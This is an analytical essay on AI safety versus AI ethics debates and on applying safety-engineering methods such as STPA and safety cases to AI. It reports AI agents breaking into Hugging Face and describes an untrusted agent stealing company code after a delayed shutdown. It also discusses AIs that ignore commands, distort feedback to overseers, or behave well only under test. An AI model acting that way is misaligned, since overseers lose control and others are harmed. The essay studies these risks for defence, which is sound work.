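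People adopt technology most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion had to wait until the previous one was safe enough. Careless companies also tended to fail. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market. If advanced AI follows this pattern, society will see many small failures before anyone trusts it with tasks where a failure could be very large.

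They admit that it doesn't always work. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds cause, so companies had little reason to fix them and regulators acted late. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

The AI Futures Project cites surveys to support its view that the least careful users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may hesitate to buy a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These surveys don't measure how much people rely on AI's answers. Hours of use are also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a single session can shape an important decision.

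The project's better argument is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for regulatory approval or rebuilding a factory. In 2025, the project expected this to lead to AI that rapidly improves itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual automation instead, because AI will still have to learn from the real world, where experiments on people and organisations are slow. The project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so slow learning is a weakness of current AI rather than an unavoidable limit.

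### What the events of 2026 change

Several developments cited in this dispute don't help to settle it. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in 2026 that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, and took this as support for the "normal" view of jobs. But Kapoor and colleagues, who include people on both sides of the dispute, had expected AI to spread gradually until it could do virtually everything the best people can, so these figures fit both views. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, similarly argues that a gradual start doesn't show how a technology will develop later.

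High benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Both groups thought AI might beat the best people on nearly all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, but they disagree about how much that would show about its ability to do real work. Disappointing models are equally weak evidence. When readers embraced the "normal" view after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that these readers may have misunderstood it.

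The Hugging Face attack bears on the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods matters less. But most of the attack came from an unreleased model, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories did not protect Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan have since stressed that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, so their case about attacks depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

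They have also said that the possibility Dario Amodei raised, of swarms of AI agents "taking over the entire internet", at least deserves study. They still reject claims that AI threatens human existence, and the attack doesn't refute that position, since people regained control once they noticed.

The two groups have named some observations that would count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if, by about 2035, someone has developed and deployed AI that matches the best people at virtually everything. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself without human researchers. The share of AI research that AI does by itself is therefore one of the most useful figures to track, but for now outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to report.

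## Does concern about extinction draw effort from present harms?

Until 2023, mostly specialists argued over the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics. It became a public quarrel four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but it asked too whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell.

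The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI could be dangerous. Its authors objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products generate. A pause on larger models would not have affected software already in use, such as the face recognition that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

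In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. CNN asked him why he hadn't spoken up when Gebru lost her job there. He answered that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

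Two of the center's own research fellows then defended work on present-day harms in The Boston Globe. They were Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the philosophers who later argued for the wide sense of "AI safety". They agreed that the risks from future systems were serious, but wanted people to avoid remarks like Hinton's. They argued that discrimination, surveillance and the possible threat to civilisation all arose because companies build AI to serve their own interests before everyone else's. They also warned that talk of large-scale risk might be little more than free advertising for AI companies unless governments regulated both present and future harms.

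In late June, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debates about risk. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that the real threat was harm AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care.

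### Four separate claims

These critics made versions of the *distraction argument*, the claim that concern about existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present-day harms. It combines four claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false. Each also has a competing explanation, in which alarm about extinction makes people take all the risks of AI more seriously.

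| What might change | How concern about extinction could reduce it | How the same concern could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern about present harms | People worry about a takeover and forget about biased software | People who hear that AI is dangerous become warier of all of it |
| Media coverage of present harms | Predictions of doom take space from stories about people already harmed | Editors assign more reporters to AI, who find other stories |
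| Money for work on present harms | Funders and researchers move from ethics to safety | New donors arrive, and those who favour ethics give more in response |
| Laws against present harms | Legislators use up their limited time on catastrophe, with encouragement from companies that prefer such laws | AI reaches the political agenda, and laws on other harms pass as well |

People can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time, but news space, grant money and parliamentary time are limited. Concern about extinction is therefore less likely to reduce public concern about present harms than to reduce the coverage, funding and parliamentary time they receive.

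*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one form of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these draw attention from current harms. A simpler explanation for why the talk and the investment grew at the same time is that ChatGPT attracted investors to AI, and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry about extinction. Even if the talk attracted investment, critics would have to show that investment makes people neglect present harms. It might instead make people notice more of these harms, because more people would be using the products.

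### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All the participants were American except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British.

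Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about the existential risks of AI, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

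The table gives the main effects of reading the headlines about existential risk. An effect of +0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
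| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three or four would still have P values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

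One result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the adjusted P value narrowly missed the significance threshold. This result was one reason to run the third study, which did not find the effect. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight fall but not with one as large as the second study found. In the first study, reading about extinction made people more likely to think that AI could cause immediate harm, as the rival story predicts, but the third study gave only weak support for that.

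People who read five headlines in a survey may react differently from people who have heard about extinction for years. The ratings also let participants express high concern about every risk at once. The first two studies asked them to rank outcomes as well, which forces a choice, but the paper's test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants also didn't have to decide what a newspaper should cover, how to spend a budget or what to put in a law.

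Some readers have nonetheless taken the study to refute the whole distraction argument. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites it as showing that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes made a more cautious claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise.

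Warnings about extinction may also move the public too little to draw much effort from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages about AI and found that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with two events from early 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest yet. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the developers dropped the project. Comparing the numbers overstates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than going to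 a protest, but the protest drew on a far larger population.

So the claim about public concern is probably false, at least for people who see only occasional warnings. Nobody has tested the effect of years of warnings as carefully.

### Media attention and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

The events of 2026 offer a better test of the claim about the media. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in protest at both companies' race to build superintelligence. He wrote on X that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Coxon put the probability at about 10% and that Dario Amodei publicly agreed with him. Within days, the *New York Times* and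 the *Financial Times* ran headlines about human extinction. Amodei also published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on how fast the technology advances.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that Coxon and others are sincere, but think the warnings are wrong and make AI less safe. They say the agents' break-ins produced only "a smattering of headlines", while Coxon's resignation drew orders of magnitude more attention. They conclude that the media favour existential risk over concerns with better evidence.

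The difference in coverage seems real, but it isn't evidence of displacement. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack in July and about its full extent in late August. Coxon didn't resign until September, so the resignation can't have reduced coverage of the attack in July. A column in the Independent Tribune was already complaining in August that a security incident at OpenAI had caused remarkably little public discussion.

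Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation doesn't depend on crowding out either. Many people say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks, but only about 0.5% name it, or technology in general, as the country's most important problem. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is easier to picture. Coxon's warning was also newsworthy because it drew attention to executives who think superintelligence could kill everyone and are racing to build it anyway.

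There is better evidence of crowding out on a much smaller scale. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly round-up on LessWrong covering the week of the resignation, says that several other items would have had their own posts in a normal week, including a measure introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Some newspapers probably also lacked space for other stories. Researchers could check how often that happened by counting articles about wrongful arrests, biased hiring tools and similar harms in the weeks before and after Coxon's post, then comparing them with the same weeks in earlier years.

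Members of the safety community reply that his warning brought more attention to the break-ins. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* supports this. It discusses Hugging Face, break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's agents, and Coxon, and uses all of them to argue for aggressive regulation. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack, who felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". For people like Cotra, the break-ins and the risk of extinction are part of the same problem, so coverage of one can hardly distract from the other.

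This is a better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than to fairness researchers. AI safety researchers have warned about break-ins by autonomous agents. A tenant whom a screening program has wrongly rejected suffers a different kind of harm, and more coverage of runaway agents may not help her.

Some researchers do connect her case to existential risk, as Kasirzadeh does with her accumulative picture. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar connection, but it describes itself as a first step and doesn't estimate the size of the effects. Someone who cared only about extinction could agree with the paper and still give nearly all their attention to runaway AI.

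Warnings of extinction could also discredit other causes. A commentator in Interconnects thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but takes seriously the chance that AI will help someone attack critical infrastructure or cause a biological disaster. He worries that people who reject the idea of extinction will dismiss these risks too. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* similarly complains that only two opinions are reaching the public: that AI may well kill everyone, and that such warnings are marketing.

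Many critics think warnings about extinction are marketing for AI companies. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. Big Technology doubts that the warnings are an advertising strategy, because the warnings encourage politicians to call for pauses just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. Sincere warnings can take up as much news coverage as cynical ones, so the motives behind them don't settle whether they distract people from present harms.

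The evidence so far shows that extinction gets more coverage than other risks from AI, but not that this reduces coverage of the others.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, long the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has committed roughly $100 million a year since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, based on Transformer's total for that period.

Funders of public-interest work on AI have made pledges of a similar size. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for such work. In October 2025, ten foundations, some of them the same, launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year.

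These figures don't establish that the two fields are equally well funded. Coefficient Giving's figure is for grants it has already committed, while Humanity AI's is a pledge of future funding. Humanity AI also covers education, culture and the effects of AI on work, so fairness research may receive only a small part of its money. Neither figure includes spending by universities and governments, or the salaries AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Companies probably spend far more on salaries for AI safety than for fairness research, though much of that safety work also makes their products more useful.

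Even perfect funding totals couldn't show whether AI safety drew money from work on present harms, because that depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. Coefficient Giving's other large causes include global health and farm animals. If it had never taken up AI safety, it would more likely have funded malaria nets than audits of hiring software. The Ford and MacArthur foundations increased their spending on AI while concern about extinction was growing, and the 2023 pledge coincided with the British government's summit on AI safety. That fits the rival account, in which concern about extinction brings money to work on present harms, although the foundations had their own reasons to act and might have given the money anyway.

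The distraction argument is more plausible where both kinds of work share a single budget. A university department that can hire one expert on AI has to choose between them, and so does a public agency with a fixed research fund. At AI companies, however, teams working on present harms and teams working on extinction risk have both lost out to products. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while hurrying to add OpenAI's models to its software. OpenAI dissolved the team working on the control of superhuman AI in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

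Fairness researchers have also lost funding for political reasons. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that it connected with diversity, equity and inclusion or with misinformation. The Trump administration had opposed such work for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

Researchers' time may be scarcer than money. Ahmed and colleagues imagined a student who moves from the ethics of computing to building language models. If many real students have done the same, AI ethics has lost potential researchers. Someone could survey new AI safety researchers about what they would otherwise have worked on. Some would say fairness, but others would probably name physics, finance or ordinary software.

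The claim that concern about extinction draws money from work on present harms is therefore unproven. It is weakest for the large philanthropists, whose spending on both kinds of work has grown, and strongest for students and for institutions with room for only one kind of expert.

### Law

The claim about law matters most to many fairness researchers, because a law can protect people who have never heard of the system used to judge them. They worry that legislators will pass a law about catastrophes, feel they have dealt with AI and turn to other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

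The European Union's AI Act gives some support to the rival account. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, with strict rules for software used in hiring, credit and policing. In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament working on the act answered the pause letter with an open letter. They found some of the pause letter's statements too alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules for general-purpose models. The final law contained both sets of rules. One case can't show what usually happens, and here the rules on present harms had been proposed two years before the pause letter.

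American states have also legislated on several kinds of harm at once. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The bills dealt with deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, among other things. Such growth would be surprising if fear of extinction were using up the states' capacity to legislate. But a count of bills doesn't show how strong they are, or which ones legislators dropped to make room.

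The US Congress has less room for both concerns, and the balance between them may be different there. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* makes the distraction argument in its title, but says lawmakers refused to regulate or tax the industry in 2026 because they feared falling behind China. That fear blocks laws against extinction as well as laws against discrimination, so ending all talk of doomsday might not help fairness researchers.

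The argument would become much stronger if Congress adopted a narrow law that companies prefer. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports on one such proposal, which would let the government stop a model only for certain imminent dangers, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. The bill would not let the government stop a hiring tool for being biased.

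Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, suggest a way to address both frontier risks and present harms. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but say these rules would not address the surveillance and market power on which those companies depend. They want Congress to set up an expert agency to enforce safety testing and protect competition and personal data. Their plan would use alarm about frontier AI to pass laws that critics of the industry have wanted for years. If Congress instead passes a frontier bill and no other AI laws for a decade, the distraction argument will have been right about American law, even if concern about extinction has not made the public worry less about present harms.

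## Do safety engineering's methods work for advanced AI?

Fairness and AI safety researchers have both borrowed from safety engineering. Fairness researchers wanted to find harms before release, since a biased system has often judged people for years before a reporter or a court discovers the bias. AI safety researchers wanted a disciplined way to study accidents that haven't happened. Hazard analysis suits both aims because it starts from what could go wrong and doesn't need a record of past failures.

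### Early borrowings

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, proposed defining safety as the reduction of both the risk and the *epistemic uncertainty* of harmful events. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing enough to state the probabilities needed to calculate risk. The definition applies to loan decisions as well as to vehicles. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. A wrong diagnosis, prison sentence or loan decision may pass it, while a blurry video does not.

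Developers usually train a model to make the smallest average error on its training data. Varshney points out that this addresses risk but not uncertainty. A lender's past customers may differ from its future ones, or include so few people from some group that the model's predictions about them are largely guesswork. A good average also means little to a hospital that will use the model on only a handful of patients. Varshney therefore looked for machine-learning counterparts to four strategies that engineers use.

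| Strategy | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Models people can interpret, without inputs that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Building a part to bear more than its expected load | Limits on the worst-case error, and on how much worse a protected group may fare |
| Safe failure | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
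| Procedural safeguards | Training and posted warnings | Public audits of code and data |

Some of these counterparts work less well than the originals. A model that can decline to answer usually does so when a case is close to the line between yes and no. Varshney warns that a case unlike anything in the training data may be far from that line, so the model answers confidently when it should have declined. He also treats the four-fifths rule for selection rates as a kind of safety factor, but a lender that approves 90% of men and 72% of women satisfies the rule while refusing women 2.8 times as often as men. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), allows some protection to come from people and procedures outside the algorithm.

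Other researchers borrowed specific methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the 2020 proposal for internal audits, uses FMEA, and later work used it to look for fairness failures. Analysts typically score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to notice, then multiply the scores to set priorities. If the retailer's analysts scored garbled CVs 5, 6 and 5, the product would be 150. A failure with the maximum severity of 10, a likelihood of 1 and a difficulty of 8 would get only 80, so a team worried about rare disasters would have to rank severity separately.

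Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied hazard analysis to existential risk in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They divided risk into a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it, and sorted research by which of the three it reduces. Alignment makes models less hazardous, for instance, while monitoring reduces exposure. This helps researchers explain what a project is for, but it doesn't show them what the hazards are in a particular system.

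### Trials with practitioners and real systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked whether people in the industry would use such methods. They interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of AI. In interviews of about an hour, participants described their current practice and then how they would apply FMEA and STPA to an AI system.

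Participants liked the methods' structure. They valued STPA for starting with the people who stand to lose something, and some already did exercises similar to FMEA. But a large model, unlike a bicycle, has no parts with separate functions that an analyst can list. Participants also doubted that they could score the likelihood of a social harm, and wondered how to apply either method to a language model with no defined use. Some asked whether an analyst should protect the company or the people its product affects.

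They expected their employers to be a bigger obstacle. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies judged teams by their launches, so teams had little reason to spend time on an analysis that might delay one.

These were first impressions, mostly from people who already specialised in responsible AI. Only two participants were engineers, and the interviews left too little time for proper feedback on STPA's last step. The study is therefore better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods find hazards.

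In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues tested STPA on three systems. One predicts sepsis in premature babies, another adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generates images that artists use for storyboards. Rismani gathered information from developers and users, carried out each analysis, and checked the resulting hazards with experts and against published research.

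The later steps of STPA needed few changes, but the first step, in which analysts name the losses and draw the system's boundary, needed a lot of reinterpretation. The losses had to include loss of privacy and of artistic diversity. The boundary had to enclose the work of collecting data, building the model and using it, because developers control those activities much better than they control what a model learns.

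The control diagrams had to allow for changing roles. The sepsis alarm only advises doctors when they may ignore it, but it partly controls them when the hospital requires them to act on it. The analysis also needed a new kind of loss scenario, in which a developer updates a model and its abilities outgrow its safeguards.

STPA can identify hazards that a fairness audit could miss. For example, a doctor who misunderstands the sepsis alarm might misdiagnose a baby, even if an audit had found the model acceptably accurate for every group. But Rismani and colleagues didn't compare STPA with another method on the same systems, so we can't tell from their study how many hazards an analysis that took less work would have found. None of the three systems was an AI agent like those that attacked Hugging Face.

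### Shutting down an untrusted agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a more advanced case, in which an AI company lets a language model run experiments on the company's secret code. The model can edit files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The loss to prevent is the theft of the company's intellectual property, and the hazard is that the model sends sensitive data outside the company.

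In one control loop, the team responsible for the safeguards can shut the agent down, relying on feedback from software monitors and human auditors who look for suspicious behaviour. The team's shutdown command could be unsafe or costly in four ways.

| Problem with the command | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent sends data out and the team doesn't shut it down |
| Unnecessary | The team shuts the agent down although no data has left |
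| Late | The team hesitates after detecting an attempt |
| Too long | The team keeps the agent shut down after dealing with the problem |

Unnecessary or overlong shutdowns would mainly delay the company's research. Mylius looks more closely at the late shutdown. In this scenario, the team detects an attempt to steal data, but the company lets the agent continue under closer watch because it is in a hurry to finish an important project, and the agent then steals the data.

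Mylius lists four causes: the company's research goals conflict with its security rules, the team wrongly believes that extra monitoring is enough, security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, and managers underestimate the cost of a theft. Each cause suggests a requirement. For example, the company could let a security officer stop the agent without a manager's consent, and forbid restarting it until the officer knows what happened.

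OpenAI faced a similar decision in June 2026, when staff advised that an ExploitGym run could continue after an alarm. The staff misunderstood what the agents might do, and commercial pressure may have played no part. OpenAI's later rule on pausing after the most severe alerts is the kind of requirement this analysis would produce.

Mylius found causes that an earlier safety-case sketch for the same scenario had left out. But that sketch wasn't meant to be complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He illustrates the effort STPA takes with a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google estimated that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents concerned the reliability of its services, so the pilot is better evidence of the effort STPA takes than of its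 value against a deceptive agent.

### A checklist for loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into a general checklist in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They took a simple loop in which people control a process that contains an AI, and asked how the AI could cause each part of the loop to fail.

People might know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much to do so, or they might react too slowly. They might misjudge its goals because it behaved well only during testing. The AI might also ignore a command, distort the information people receive, or claim that whoever gave the command is an impostor. In STPA's terms, many of the dangers AI safety researchers describe are flaws in a controller's process model or in the feedback it receives.

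Barrett and colleagues tried the checklist on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent searches chats for bomb threats, and found that many entries applied. This is weak evidence, since they wrote both the checklist and the case. They also covered only systems in operation, and left out AI that modifies itself and groups of agents. Their analysis therefore does not cover the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents co-operated.

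They acknowledge that there can't yet be evidence on whether the framework would work for an AI more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody could control such a system, trying to draw its control structure might reveal this and give designers a reason not to build it. That is sensible, but it assumes the designers would notice the flaw in their diagram before the AI exploited it.

### How a safety case for a frontier model works

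Mylius shows how to turn a hazard analysis, which identifies what needs controlling, into a safety case, which is an argument that the controls are good enough. The developer claims that a model is safe to use in a particular setting, then divides this into smaller claims that it has prevented each loss, each hazard that could lead to that loss, and each unsafe action that could lead to that hazard. For each of the lowest-level claims, the developer needs evidence that a specific safeguard works.

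A much shortened case for the agent that works on secret code might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Using this agent on internal experiments for six months carries an acceptably low risk of code theft |
| Argument | Safeguards block almost every attempt, and the team shuts the agent down after the first attempt it detects |
| Evidence | A team of attackers made 300 realistic attempts, and the safeguards detected and blocked all of them |
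| Stated limits | The case covers one version of the model with fixed access, working alone, and assumes it is no better at theft than the attackers |

If 300 attempts all fail, the calculation for clean records gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The risk of theft stays near or below 1% if the team stops the agent after the first blocked attempt, but it could be as high as 63% if managers let the agent make 100 independent attempts. The shutdown procedure is therefore as important to the case as the test result, and the developer needs evidence that staff would follow it under pressure.

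This is a *control* argument, meant to hold even if the model tries to cause harm. Developers can also make an *inability* argument, that the model can't cause the harm in question. Inability is easier to support for a weak model, but the argument fails once a new version gains the missing skill.

Most leading AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they promise protective measures once a model reaches certain capabilities. Mylius found that the frameworks he examined mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Google DeepMind's framework includes a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Since September 2025, it has also included such reviews before some large-scale internal uses. Most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on a model that OpenAI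 never intended to release, so a safety case required only before release would not have covered them. Developers therefore also need safety cases for training and testing.

### Where the methods fit badly

A general-purpose model has no single stated use for a hazard analysis to start from. Rismani and colleagues therefore analysed the use of an image generator for one task, making a storyboard, so that they could see who controlled the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. Customers can do the same for their own uses, but a model's developer can't do a separate analysis for each of millions of users. The developer can analyse its own training, testing and security, and tell customers which uses it hasn't assessed.

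AI also has no agreed list of losses. Everyone wants aircraft not to crash, but people disagree about what the makers of an image generator owe artists. Rismani and colleagues reply that STPA requires analysts to write down the losses at the start, so other people can see what is missing. Mylius's list, for example, has six losses, from stolen code to fines and a damaged reputation, and all of them fall on the AI company. He says a full analysis might include other parties, such as the state. An analyst at OpenAI who used only his list could have recorded the break-in at Hugging Face as a legal and reputational problem for OpenAI.

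A model that behaves differently under test is a harder problem because it makes test results less reliable as evidence. Analysts using STPA can list this possibility, as Barrett and colleagues do, and their analysis can prompt a company to monitor the model after testing. But they can't use STPA to determine whether a good test result is genuine. In the example safety case, human attackers stand in for the model, so the result doesn't depend on the model showing its true abilities, but it still depends on the assumption that the model is no better at theft than the attackers are.

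Developers also usually assess themselves. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because the people responsible for it assumed the aircraft was safe. In a more recent example from Kroll and colleagues, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing an assumption in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later after rates rose. An AI company could similarly rewrite its safety case until it supports a launch. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the launch would make this harder.

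### Khlaaf and "Unsafe at any AUC"

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked with OpenAI on hazard analysis, argues that AI laboratories use the vocabulary of safety engineering without meeting its requirements. In a 2023 paper, she objected to treating alignment as safety. As Kroll and colleagues summarise her view, methods such as alignment and fine-tuning describe how a model should function, so they aren't safety measures. A model can do what its developer intended and still hurt someone. Khlaaf wanted developers to define where and how a system will operate before assessing its risk, and she recommended STPA for studying how its parts interact.

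In 2025, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies and AI safety organisations were replacing established methods with vaguer ones, and so lowering the standard for military AI. They called this "safety revisionism". Society had settled how much risk it would accept from nuclear plants, but AI companies were largely setting the limit for AI themselves.

The criticism is fair about company documents that present a set of test scores as proof of safety, but it is less convincing as a reason to exclude alignment from safety work. In STPA, anything that keeps a system within its limits can serve as a control, including a model's own behaviour. For example, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Too many others joined for anyone to rely on refusal alone, but a better-aligned model would have left less for the other safeguards to prevent.

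In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its AUC, a standard score for how well a model separates two classes. For example, a filter with an AUC of 0.95 rates a random harmful output as more dangerous than a random harmless one 95% of the time. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too new for old methods, citing how technology companies keep large online services running.

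These companies often set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the service exceeds its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again, and a manager who overrules them has to justify the decision. Software companies can therefore accept discipline that slows them down. But Kroll and colleagues concede that this works because the companies' leaders value reliability. A company loses its own customers when its service fails, whereas much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders. They think regulation may have to supply the incentive to prevent such harm.

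They are less persuasive when they dismiss questions about the risks of hypothetical future AI, because work by Mylius and by Barrett and colleagues shows that STPA can at least organise questions about loss of control. But nobody can yet describe what a much more capable AI would do in as much detail as designers can describe an unbuilt aircraft, because the designers know the physics and choose the parts.

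Kroll and colleagues also doubt that STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, will translate easily to AI. An analysis is valid only for the system as it was diagrammed. They fear that more detailed diagrams will make people more likely to assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete.

### What developers can use now

Developers can already use STPA on a specific deployment, because they can map who is able to stop the system, and what those people need to know in time to do so, without understanding the model's inner workings. They can also investigate accidents with its companion method, CAST, which analysts have applied to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 financial crisis. Neither method requires developers to settle whether an AI has goals of its own.

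Safety cases need more adaptation. An aircraft's design changes slowly, but a developer may update a model within weeks, so each case should state which changes make it invalid. It should also cover harm to outsiders, and its evidence should hold up even if the model can detect that it is being tested. Ryan Greenblatt argued in January 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, because they would struggle to secure their models and to rule out scheming. Mylius replies that a hazard analysis is still useful to a company that deploys a model without such a case, because it shows the risk more accurately.

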